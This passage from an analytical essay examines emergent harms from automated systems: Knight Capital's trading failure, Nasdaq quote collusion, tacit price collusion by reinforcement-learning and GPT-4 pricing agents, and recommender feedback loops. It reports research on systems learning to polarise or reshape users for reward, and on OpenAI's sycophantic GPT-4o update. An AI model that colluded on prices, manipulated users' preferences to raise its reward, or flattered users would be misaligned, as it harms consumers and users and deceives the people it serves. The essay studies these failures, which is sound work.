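Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight had written new code for a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installed the code on seven servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had completed a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades without testing how this affected Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders long after it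 should have stopped. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight had a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the program and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

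Once trading began, senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop new orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it, a check that would have exposed the fault whatever its cause. Trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to malfunction too.

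The SEC published its findings more than 14 months later. It also criticised Knight's response to an accident in October 2011, when the firm mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had corrected that fault without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

The Nasdaq dealers Christie and Schultz studied were human, and no crash drew attention to them. A single quote of $20.25, which is an even eighth, is not unusual. But if odd and even eighths were equally likely, 20 unrelated quotes with no odd eighths would occur by chance about once in a million times. Christie and Schultz also looked at similar companies traded on other US exchanges, where odd eighths were common.

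All the dealers in a share followed much the same convention, so an auditor who thought to count the eighths of a dollar in the quoted prices could have found the pattern in one dealer's records.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen shares changed their habit on 27 May, which cut the gap between buying and selling prices by nearly half. A follow-up study by Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that virtually all the individual dealers in Apple and Intel had changed together.

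The official explanation came two years later, in 1996, when the US Justice Department settled with 24 firms. It alleged that dealers had upheld the convention partly by telephoning and pressuring those who broke it. If so, the collusion was not entirely tacit.

### How programs learn to punish price cuts

Pricing programs can reach a similar result without any contact. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of scores, one for each action in each situation. Here the situation *s* is the prices that the sellers charged recently, and the action *a* is the price to charge now. After each round the program updates one score:

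new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit + δ × best Q(*s*′)].

The program moves the old score a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate. The new estimate is the profit it has just made plus δ times the best score available in the next situation, *s*′. Because δ is less than 1, later profit counts for less than immediate profit. The program usually chooses the price with the highest score, but sometimes tries a random one to gain experience. Nothing in this procedure refers to agreements or punishment.

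Each seller has a reason to undercut the other. In the two-seller version of the market, each unit costs 1 to supply. With demand scaled to 100 potential customers a round, the profits are as follows.

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the price that is best for them jointly, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
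| First seller undercuts at 1.66, second stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

At the competitive price, neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price. A seller that undercuts the joint price gains about 7 for one round. If this leads both sellers to charge the competitive price in the next round, the seller that undercut loses about 11 compared with staying at the joint price. Even a brief punishment can therefore make undercutting unprofitable, provided the seller gives enough weight to later profit.

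Calvano and colleagues found that the programs learned to punish in this way purely by trial and error. If one seller cut its price, the other temporarily cut its own, and both gradually returned to the earlier level. Prices typically settled somewhat below the level that would maximise the sellers' combined profit, but well above the competitive level. The collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but was still substantial with three or four.

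High prices alone do not show that programs have learned to collude. An earlier study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that learning sellers held back output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory of past actions and could not punish anybody. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn their best strategy. Punishment is better evidence because it shows that the high price recovers after a disturbance. Programs that restore the price in this way "pursue" it in the strong sense of premise 1. Each aims only at its own profit, but together they restore a price that neither could maintain alone.

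### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect in a real market. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public office in real time, partly because the authorities were worried about tacit collusion. Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, and Assad and colleagues had price data for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

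The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in three measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

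Stations that adopt new software may differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand may subsidise software for all its stations, whoever manages them. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 9 per cent on average.

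The effect varied with local competition. Stations with no competitor in their postcode area saw no significant change in margins after adopting the software. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent, if both did. Better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests that adoption weakened competition.

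Even where both stations had adopted the programs, margins did not begin to rise until about a year later. In these markets, a station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Both findings are consistent with the programs slowly learning that undercutting is unprofitable, but the evidence is indirect because nobody outside the companies saw the programs' rules.

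On a 50-litre tank, 3.2 cents a litre comes to €1.60, which a driver can easily miss when prices change several times a day. Although the authorities had the prices from the start, the first version of the study did not appear until 2020, three years after the software spread. The price data also did not record which stations had bought the software, the information an investigator would most want.

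The estimates changed between versions of the study, but the main pattern did not. In 2020, Assad and colleagues estimated the effect at 28 per cent where both stations adopted, rather than 38. Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) summarised a later version that used four markers of adoption instead of three. That version classified only about 20 per cent of stations as adopters and found an average effect of about 15 per cent, rising to almost 40 per cent in small markets where every station adopted. In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) concluded that margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if all of them adopt.

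*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses detailed information about which Swedish fuel stations used which algorithm from 2021 to 2023, so it does not have to infer adoption. Margins at stations with AI pricing were on average somewhat lower, although these stations charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. But only a handful of stations used AI, so local rivals would seldom all have adopted it, which was the condition that mattered in Germany. The Swedish result therefore counts against a general claim that AI raises fuel prices, but is weaker evidence about what happens when all competitors use it.

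### Two routes to collusion in trading

A trader with private information about a share's true value can also make more money by trading in small amounts, because a large order moves the price and reveals the information. Several informed traders would earn more in total if they all did this, but each is tempted to trade more than the others.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated such traders with reinforcement-learning programs. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude. They did so in two different ways.

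The first resembles punishing a rival for cutting prices. When there is little random trading, the price shows fairly clearly whether somebody has traded too aggressively. The programs learn to trade gently while the price looks normal and to trade aggressively for a time after it moves too far. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through artificial intelligence.

They call the other route artificial stupidity. When random trading is heavy, an aggressive strategy sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck. The program then gives the strategy a low score and rarely tries it again, so the score stays too low. When good luck makes a score too high, the program keeps using the strategy, and later results soon correct the score. If all the programs learn in this lopsided way, they all abandon aggressive trading, and each benefits because the others have done the same.

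An investigator could expose the first route by making one trader deviate and watching for retaliation. That test would miss the second route, which involves no retaliation, and examining any one program would show only excessive caution. Although the second route doesn't meet an economist's definition of collusion, it can cost other investors money just as the first can.

### Language models that set prices

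Language models do not need to learn pricing by trial and error, because they already have general knowledge from training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used much the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues but let GPT-4 set the prices. Each model received its own sales and profits and both sellers' past prices, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The models could communicate only through prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer.

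The researchers ran each of two sets of instructions 21 times, for 300 rounds each time. The first set repeatedly told the model to protect profitability. The second encouraged it to experiment and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, but they were much higher with the first, and total profits were close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned. A manager could easily have written either set without thinking about competition law.

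To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the models' written plans. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences (under 0.3%) mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model set substantially higher prices than before. Concern about price wars was therefore one cause of the high prices, but someone who read a small sample of the plans could easily have missed it.

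The August 2026 version of the study found the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.2 and in auctions. Language models may also collude by dividing up markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that models did this when they decided how much of several goods to produce.

These are small simulated markets, and real ones may have more sellers, less visible prices and new competitors who enter when profits are high. But Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods.

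### Do the simulations prove too much?

Critics have concentrated on Q-learning. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue that it learns to collude too slowly to matter to a firm. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that their programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. At 500,000 rounds, two petrol stations changing their prices ten times a day would need about 137 years, and two online shops changing theirs every minute would need nearly a year.

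The critics also object that the simulations make every seller use the same algorithm. A real competitor could choose a different one, or exploit a rival's algorithm while it was still learning. If collusion required identical algorithms, it would break down easily in a market where firms choose their own.

One reply is that prices begin to rise long before learning is complete, as Calvano and colleagues observed. Companies can also train a program before they use it. According to Clark and Ershov, commercial pricing software starts with historical data and then keeps learning from live results. This might explain how German stations showed an effect after a year, but it is equally possible that their software did not use Q-learning.

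Sellers often do buy the same learning software. Harrington (2024) names one developer, a2i Systems, whose software many German petrol stations adopted. But a shared supplier could also explain the German results differently, since its design or data could have coordinated prices. In that case there would be a specific place to inspect, and premise 1 would not hold. Clark and Ershov could not tell which rivals used the same software. They also stressed that they knew of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any software company or fuel brand.

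The objections are convincing for Q-learning that starts with no prior knowledge in a slow market. They are much weaker for language models, which reached high prices within 300 rounds and also did so when the two sellers used different kinds of agent. Nobody yet knows what in a language model's training makes it avoid price wars. If sellers' models all learned this from similar texts, testing one model in a simulated market might reveal the behaviour they share.

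### What competition authorities can act on

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices as such. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company would not break the law in most jurisdictions by independently adopting software that learns to keep prices high. An authority could therefore notice the high prices and trace them to the software, but have no legal case against the company.

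The main American cases concern shared software instead. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that many large landlords were setting rents with a program from RealPage that drew on their competitors' private data. By mid-2023 tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits. The Justice Department sued in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would stop RealPage from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and would let it train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old.

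In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Las Vegas hotels, finding that the competing hotels had not restrained trade merely by buying the same pricing software. New York and California passed laws on shared pricing algorithms that autumn. All these measures address a common supplier or common data, so they would not cover two sellers whose separate programs had learned to punish each other's price cuts.

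Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal competition cases, warned companies against blaming their software: "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning puts pressure on companies to understand their pricing tools, but it does not make tacit collusion illegal.

Even after an authority has found a problem, the remedy can also weaken competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied an Australian case in which petrol retailers shared detailed, rapidly updated prices. Under the settlement, one retailer lost access to its rivals' data while the others kept theirs. Competition then weakened and margins rose. A retailer that cannot see its rivals' price cuts cannot respond quickly, which commits it to its own price and gives the others less reason to compete.

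## Recommender systems: feedback loops that their operators did not see

A *recommender system* is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. Its choices can change what people want, and it then learns from the people it has influenced. This is a *feedback loop*, a process in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from or responds to.

### How the loop works

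On a social network, each round of the loop has four steps.

1. The system predicts how likely a user is to click on each available post and shows the posts with the highest predictions.
2. The user clicks on some posts and ignores others.
3. The system learns from these clicks and adjusts its predictions.
4. The posts slightly change what the user likes.

The next round therefore starts with a different model and a slightly different user. Engineers plan the change to the model, but they can easily overlook the change in the user because no log records a user's tastes directly. If a user clicks on more and more football posts, the system may have discovered an old interest or created a new one, and the clicks look the same either way.

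The loop involves many components. *The Myth of the Algorithm*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a typical platform as a set of interconnected models that rank posts, suggest accounts to follow, answer searches and score posts for toxicity. When a user follows a suggested account, the ranking model later has different posts to choose from. The essay concludes that "the algorithm" is really the entire system.

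### When interest settles and when it runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied the fourth step separately by supposing that a system keeps showing one user the same kind of item. Let *μ*ₜ be the user's interest after *t* showings, positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. In their simplest model, each showing changes interest by an amount that depends on its current level:

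*μ*ₜ₊₁ = *μ*ₜ + *kμ*ₜ + *b*.

Here *b* is a constant push, and *k* is the strength with which existing interest feeds on itself. Interest stops changing when *kμ* + *b* = 0, so its resting level is *μ** = −*b*/*k*. Subtracting *μ** from both sides of the equation gives

*μ*ₜ₊₁ − *μ** = (1 + *k*)(*μ*ₜ − *μ**).

Each showing therefore multiplies the distance from the resting level by 1 + *k*. If *k* is between −2 and 0, the distance shrinks and interest settles. For example, with *k* = −0.01 and *b* = 0.02, interest settles at 2, and each showing closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap, as the bots did when they steered opinion towards a fixed level. A user who gets bored with repetition might behave like this.

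If *k* is positive, the distance from the resting level grows exponentially, which Jiang and colleagues call degeneration. With *k* = 0.01, the distance doubles about every 70 showings. A user who starts just above the resting level likes the item more and more, while one who starts just below it comes to dislike it more and more.

Real clicking has a ceiling, since nobody can click on more than every post. In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues therefore set the probability of a click at 1/(1 + *e*^(−*μ*)), which never exceeds 1. A click then raises interest by a small amount *δ*, and ignoring the item lowers it by *δ*. The average change per showing is

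*δ* × (probability of a click − probability of no click).

Suppose *δ* is 0.01, the largest step in the simulations, and interest starts at 0.5. At first the user clicks 62 per cent of the time, so interest rises by an average of about 0.0025 per showing, a quarter of each random step up or down. On average, the click rate reaches about 73 per cent after 145 showings and 99 per cent after 635. If clicking made the user slightly bored instead, interest would return towards zero.

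An operator watching the usual measures would see only improvement, because both clicks and prediction accuracy rise. The best possible prediction of whether this user will click is right 62 per cent of the time at the start and 99 per cent of the time by the end, because the user has become more predictable.

In this model, a recommender system affects how fast degeneration happens by controlling how often each item appears, but it cannot create the tendency to degenerate. Jiang and colleagues simulated systems that showed a user five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 rounds. Under every method except random selection, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five. A system given the user's exact current interests caused faster degeneration than two standard methods that had to estimate them.

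Adding a little randomness to the perfect system made the problem worse, because it helped the system find the items whose appeal grew fastest. Larger amounts slowed the process. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items at a steady rate or faster, so that no item had to appear indefinitely.

Jiang and colleagues used only synthetic data, with one user and items that do not affect each other. They derived what follows if interest reinforces itself, but did not measure how often real interests do so.

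### The incentive to change users

So far the change in users has been a side effect. But a system judged on long-run results, like the bots that learned to make users partisan, may score better if it changes its users.

Suppose a system shows a user one post a day for 100 days. The user clicks on neutral posts at a constant rate of 30 per cent. The rate for partisan posts starts at 20 per cent and rises by one percentage point each time one is shown, up to 60 per cent. A system that maximises each day's clicks will always show neutral posts and collect about 30 clicks. One that always shows partisan posts will collect about 52, although its total will be behind for the first three weeks. A company that compared the two systems in a two-week trial would therefore choose the one that shows neutral posts. It would choose the system that made its users partisan if it compared total clicks over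 all 100 days.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this kind of incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as its users' tastes. The incentive to cause such a change can stay hidden while training rewards only immediate results, but changing the training method can reveal it. In their simulations, adding meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how a program learns, sometimes had this effect. An engineer could therefore introduce the incentive while trying only to make the system learn better. Their remedy was to keep moving learners between different groups of users, so that a learner that changed its users would not benefit from the change.

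Evans and Kasirzadeh call the version that looks deliberate "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They simulated a system that recommends political media and trained it with Q-learning, the method used in the pricing experiments. It learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, which made its later recommendations succeed more reliably. They argue that existing methods for stopping programs from tampering with their own rewards do not work here, because influencing the user is part of what a recommender system does.

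Whether a recommender system serves its users well depends on which of their tastes count. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) compares two simulated systems, one trained only to maximise long-run engagement and the other trained with a penalty for shifting users' preferences, and scores both against three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
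|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes after the system had influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' tastes at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system scored best on the standard it had helped to create and badly on the other two. An operator who measured only current satisfaction would have preferred this version. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the system on a model of users instead of giving it direct access to the users' simulated preferences.

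All these results come from simulations in which the researchers decided how easily users change. The results show that ordinary training methods can produce a system that scores better by changing people, if there is a way to do so. Real users may be harder to change, or may leave.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the site would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe how the company then scored "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, even if the comment was angry. Ten significant comments were therefore worth three times as much as 100 likes, before adjustments for how well people knew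 each other.

The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed a decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook daily. But many of the users Facebook's data scientists surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest, and that this put pressure on his staff to make more of it.

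Political parties were learning from the same signals. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. The feedback loop therefore included both the writers and readers of posts. This could happen without any single component of the ranking system favouring negative politics.

Some of Facebook's staff did see the problem within months, so the company failed mainly in how it responded. In spring 2020, it reduced the weight on likely reshares for political and health information. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg resisted a broader change that April if it would noticeably reduce interactions, which the points system was meant to increase. Facebook did not announce wider tests of a similar change until August 2021, more than three and a half years after the original announcement.

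Outsiders could see part of the pattern earlier. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab covered measurements by the tracking company NewsWhip showing that divisive topics were prominent and the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab cautioned that such material might have increased anyway. Facebook's spokesman also told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. The documents are good evidence that the new ranking rewarded anger, but they don't show how much it changed anyone's politics.

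### A fault that stayed hidden from 2019

Facebook also makes some posts less visible without deleting them, such as those from accounts that have repeatedly spread misinformation. A software fault disrupted this process. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which drew on an internal report, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation. Views of posts from repeat offenders rose by as much as 30 per cent worldwide, and the fault exposed up to half of all views of the main feed to potentially harmful material.

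The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks but returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault had therefore existed for at least 21 months before anybody noticed its effects, and diagnosing it took about five more months.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it had detected five small, temporary increases and that the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on its measures. Carpenter (2022) pointed out in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* that the company gave no data to support this. The internal report did not make clear how many posts had benefited or how many extra views they had received.

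Although this was an ordinary bug rather than a feedback loop, it shows that even a company watching the right aggregate variable can take months to trace a change in it to a particular piece of software. This was harder because the effect was intermittent, and each time the surge faded the engineers could no longer observe the fault.

### Twitter's unequal amplification

When Twitter began to rank posts by predicted relevance in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on a feed that showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this control group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They examined posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020.

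Their measure, *amplification*, is how much more likely somebody with the ranked feed was to see a post from a given party. Zero means no difference, and 100 per cent means twice the audience. In Canada, ranking amplified the Liberals by 43 per cent and the Conservatives by 167 per cent. In Britain, the figures were 112 per cent for Labour and 176 per cent for the Conservatives. Ranking amplified the main party of the right significantly more than the main party of the left in every country studied except Germany. It generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

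However, when Huszár and colleagues tested politicians individually, they found no significant relationship between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. In the first party, both politicians used to reach the same 100 people, but now each reaches a separate 200, so the party's audience grows from 100 to 400. In the second, they used to reach separate groups of 100 but now reach the same 200, so the party's audience stays at 200. An auditor who checked the four politicians separately would find equal gains.

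Twitter could not say why the parties differed. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter research reveals its algorithm prefers right-leaning content* reported that Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, asked whether the cause was unintended bias in the model, the way people tweet, or both. Parties may use Twitter differently, and the ranking model may respond to these differences even if it contains nothing about politics. The study also does not show how long the imbalance had existed before 2020.

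The control group was also indirectly exposed to the ranking, because its members saw posts that users with ranked feeds had shared. Huszár and colleagues therefore think their figures probably underestimate the effect. Twitter meanwhile used comparisons between the groups to improve the ranking, so the system under study kept changing in response.

The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls this the best measurement of its kind but identifies a deeper problem with using an unranked feed as the baseline. If a platform has promoted certain accounts in the past, more people now follow them, so their posts also appear more often in the unranked feed. In the essay's simulation, a ranking system gave some accounts an undeserved boost for 50 rounds, and users followed some of the accounts they saw. The baseline absorbed this earlier bias, much as a rolling average absorbs drift.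 Comparison with it then made the favoured accounts look disadvantaged if the current boost was small, and barely amplified even if it was large.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, user ratings created a similar loop in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave its answers as an additional reward when training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The updated model became *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

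OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the error in unusual detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent information. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

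OpenAI's standard tests generally produced good results, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its approval process, and it decided to trust the users' response over the testers' unease.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not measured sycophancy before the release.

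In its first statement, excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a compliment a thumbs-up today even if months of compliments would serve them badly. The episode is good evidence that separate tests can miss a combined effect, but weak evidence about slow effects, because the change was abrupt and OpenAI reversed it within days.

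### Does ranking change what people think?

Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily change their opinions. Studies of ranking and attitudes disagree, partly because they measure different things.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten posts from the ranked feed and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about every post in random order. Political posts in the ranked feed expressed much more anger than the unranked ones (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers feel slightly worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations). Readers also said they wanted the ranked political posts less than the unranked ones.

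These are people's reactions immediately after reading a post, and they may fade by the next day. Milli and colleagues contrast them with a 2023 study in which Andrew Guess and others changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. Guess and others found no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards the opposing party between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

Other research also makes the algorithm look less important. A 2015 study of Facebook, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that people's own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to create echo chambers. According to Milli and colleagues, studies found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many observers had earlier believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step.

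The strongest evidence of an effect on opinions comes from X (formerly Twitter). In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment covered 4,965 people, according to Nature Asia. Some switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and others switched the other way.

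Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had little effect on opinions, partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow afterwards.

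This asymmetry could explain why the experiments on Meta's platforms found no effect. They switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it, so they could have missed an earlier influence. But Facebook and X rank posts differently, and an experiment on X cannot show that Facebook's ranking had already changed anybody's views.

The result gives some support to premise 5, that a shift may be hard to reverse, because removing the cause did not remove its effect within seven weeks. It also counts against assuming that such effects are too slow to find, since researchers detected this one in less than two months with a few thousand participants. They found no effect on which party people identified with, but the University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, suggests that party identity may take much longer to change.

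### What short experiments can miss

A short experiment could miss a slow effect. Suppose a ranked feed moves opinion at the rate in the moderation-bot example, 0.01 points a day or about 11 points in three years, and that individuals' opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. After seven weeks, the feed would have moved its users by 0.49 points. In an experiment with 5,000 people in two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.57 points, which is larger than the effect. Researchers would need about 60,000 people for the effect to reach three standard errors, though fewer if they measured each person's change from an earlier survey.

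Adding participants would not help detect an effect that reaches both groups. If parties write angrier posts because ranking rewards such posts, people with unranked feeds see them too. Comparing the two groups therefore misses this part of the effect, however large it is. Milli and colleagues identify this as a limitation of both their own study and the one by Guess and others.

However, no experiment could refute the claim if its supporters treat every positive finding as confirmation and every null finding as a sign that the experiment was too short or that the effect reaches everybody equally. Long-term trends don't solve the problem, because almost any slow change in politics could seem to fit the claim.

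The claim becomes testable if its defenders say beforehand how fast they expect opinions to move. A null result then limits the possible speed. Even if the experiment with 5,000 people found no difference at all, that would be weak evidence against slow effects. Its 95 per cent margin of error would be about 1.1 points, which would still allow a steady push that moves opinion by 25 points in three years. The same result from 100,000 people over six months would reduce that limit to about 1.5 points.

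Testing for an effect that reaches everybody requires a different kind of prediction. For example, if Facebook's 2018 change made political parties more negative, the anger in their Facebook posts should have increased more than the anger in their speeches and press releases over the same period. Anyone who accepted this test in advance would have to drop or at least weaken the claim if no such difference appeared.

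## Whether these cases are genuine precedents

Seven of the cases from markets, social networks and chatbots resemble what the argument describes closely enough that someone could cite them as precedents. They differ too much for a single verdict, so each needs to be scored separately against the same criteria.

### Five criteria

A complete precedent would meet all five of these.

1. The system steered towards an outcome and would have compensated for a disturbance.
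2. No single component or person held that outcome as a goal.
3. The effect built up slowly.
4. Monitoring existed and failed.
5. The behaviour came from learning, not from a fixed rule or a fault.

The criterion of steering towards an outcome that nobody holds as a goal corresponds to the strong reading of premise 1. Slow build-up corresponds to premise 2, and failed monitoring to premises 3 and 4. Learning is not part of any premise, but it affects how relevant a case is to modern AI. A company can permanently delete a faulty line of code, whereas a learned behaviour may return when the company retrains the system on similar data. The criteria do not cover premise 5, because a case could meet all of them and still be easy to correct.

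The scores depend on which outcome is chosen. For example, Facebook's ranking certainly steered towards comments and reactions, but Facebook wanted those. The relevant outcome is the anger in political posts.

| Case and outcome | Steered and compensated? | Nobody's goal? | Slow? | Monitoring failed? | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash: collapse in prices | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
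| Knight Capital: millions of unwanted trades | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nasdaq quotes: wide gap between buying and selling prices | Yes | No | Unclear | Partly | No |
| German petrol stations: higher margins | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking change: angrier political posts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Facebook's ranking fault: more views of misinformation | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
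| GPT-4o update: flattery | Only in training | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

No case meets all five criteria. The German petrol stations and Facebook's 2018 ranking change come closest. Knight Capital and the ranking fault count as nobody's goal only in the sense that nobody intends an accident.

### The hard calls

In the flash crash, nothing in the market acted to keep prices low. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account that an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds about 13 minutes after the large sale began, and that prices then stabilised and started to recover.

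That safeguard worked, so the monitoring only partly failed. An anomaly detector that checked traders individually would not have flagged the busiest high-frequency traders, because their trading pattern stayed the same. It might have flagged the less active market makers, whose pattern did change, according to Kirilenko and colleagues.

Nasdaq is a difficult case because people enforced the convention without formally agreeing on it. The Justice Department's complaint, described in a notice on GovInfo, alleged an agreement to fix prices, but the department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers. The SEC's 1996 report on Nasdaq reached a consistent conclusion. Still, one trader told the SEC that he had telephoned a dealer to make the dealer's quotes conform to "what I thought was the right thing to do", and others refused to trade with dealers who broke the convention.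 This is equally good evidence that the system compensated for disturbances and that some people held the convention as a goal. It is unclear how quickly the convention developed because nobody recorded how it began, though a trader with 35 years' experience said it was older than his career.

The monitoring of Nasdaq also failed in an unusual way, because the industry body with a legal duty to police the market, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), knew of the convention by 1990 but failed to act on it. At a committee meeting that June, members described it as an "ethic" and said that dealers who narrowed their prices could expect telephone calls. The committee left the matter to a trade association. In June 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's management a memo that noted the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who offered better prices, but the NASD still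 did not investigate.

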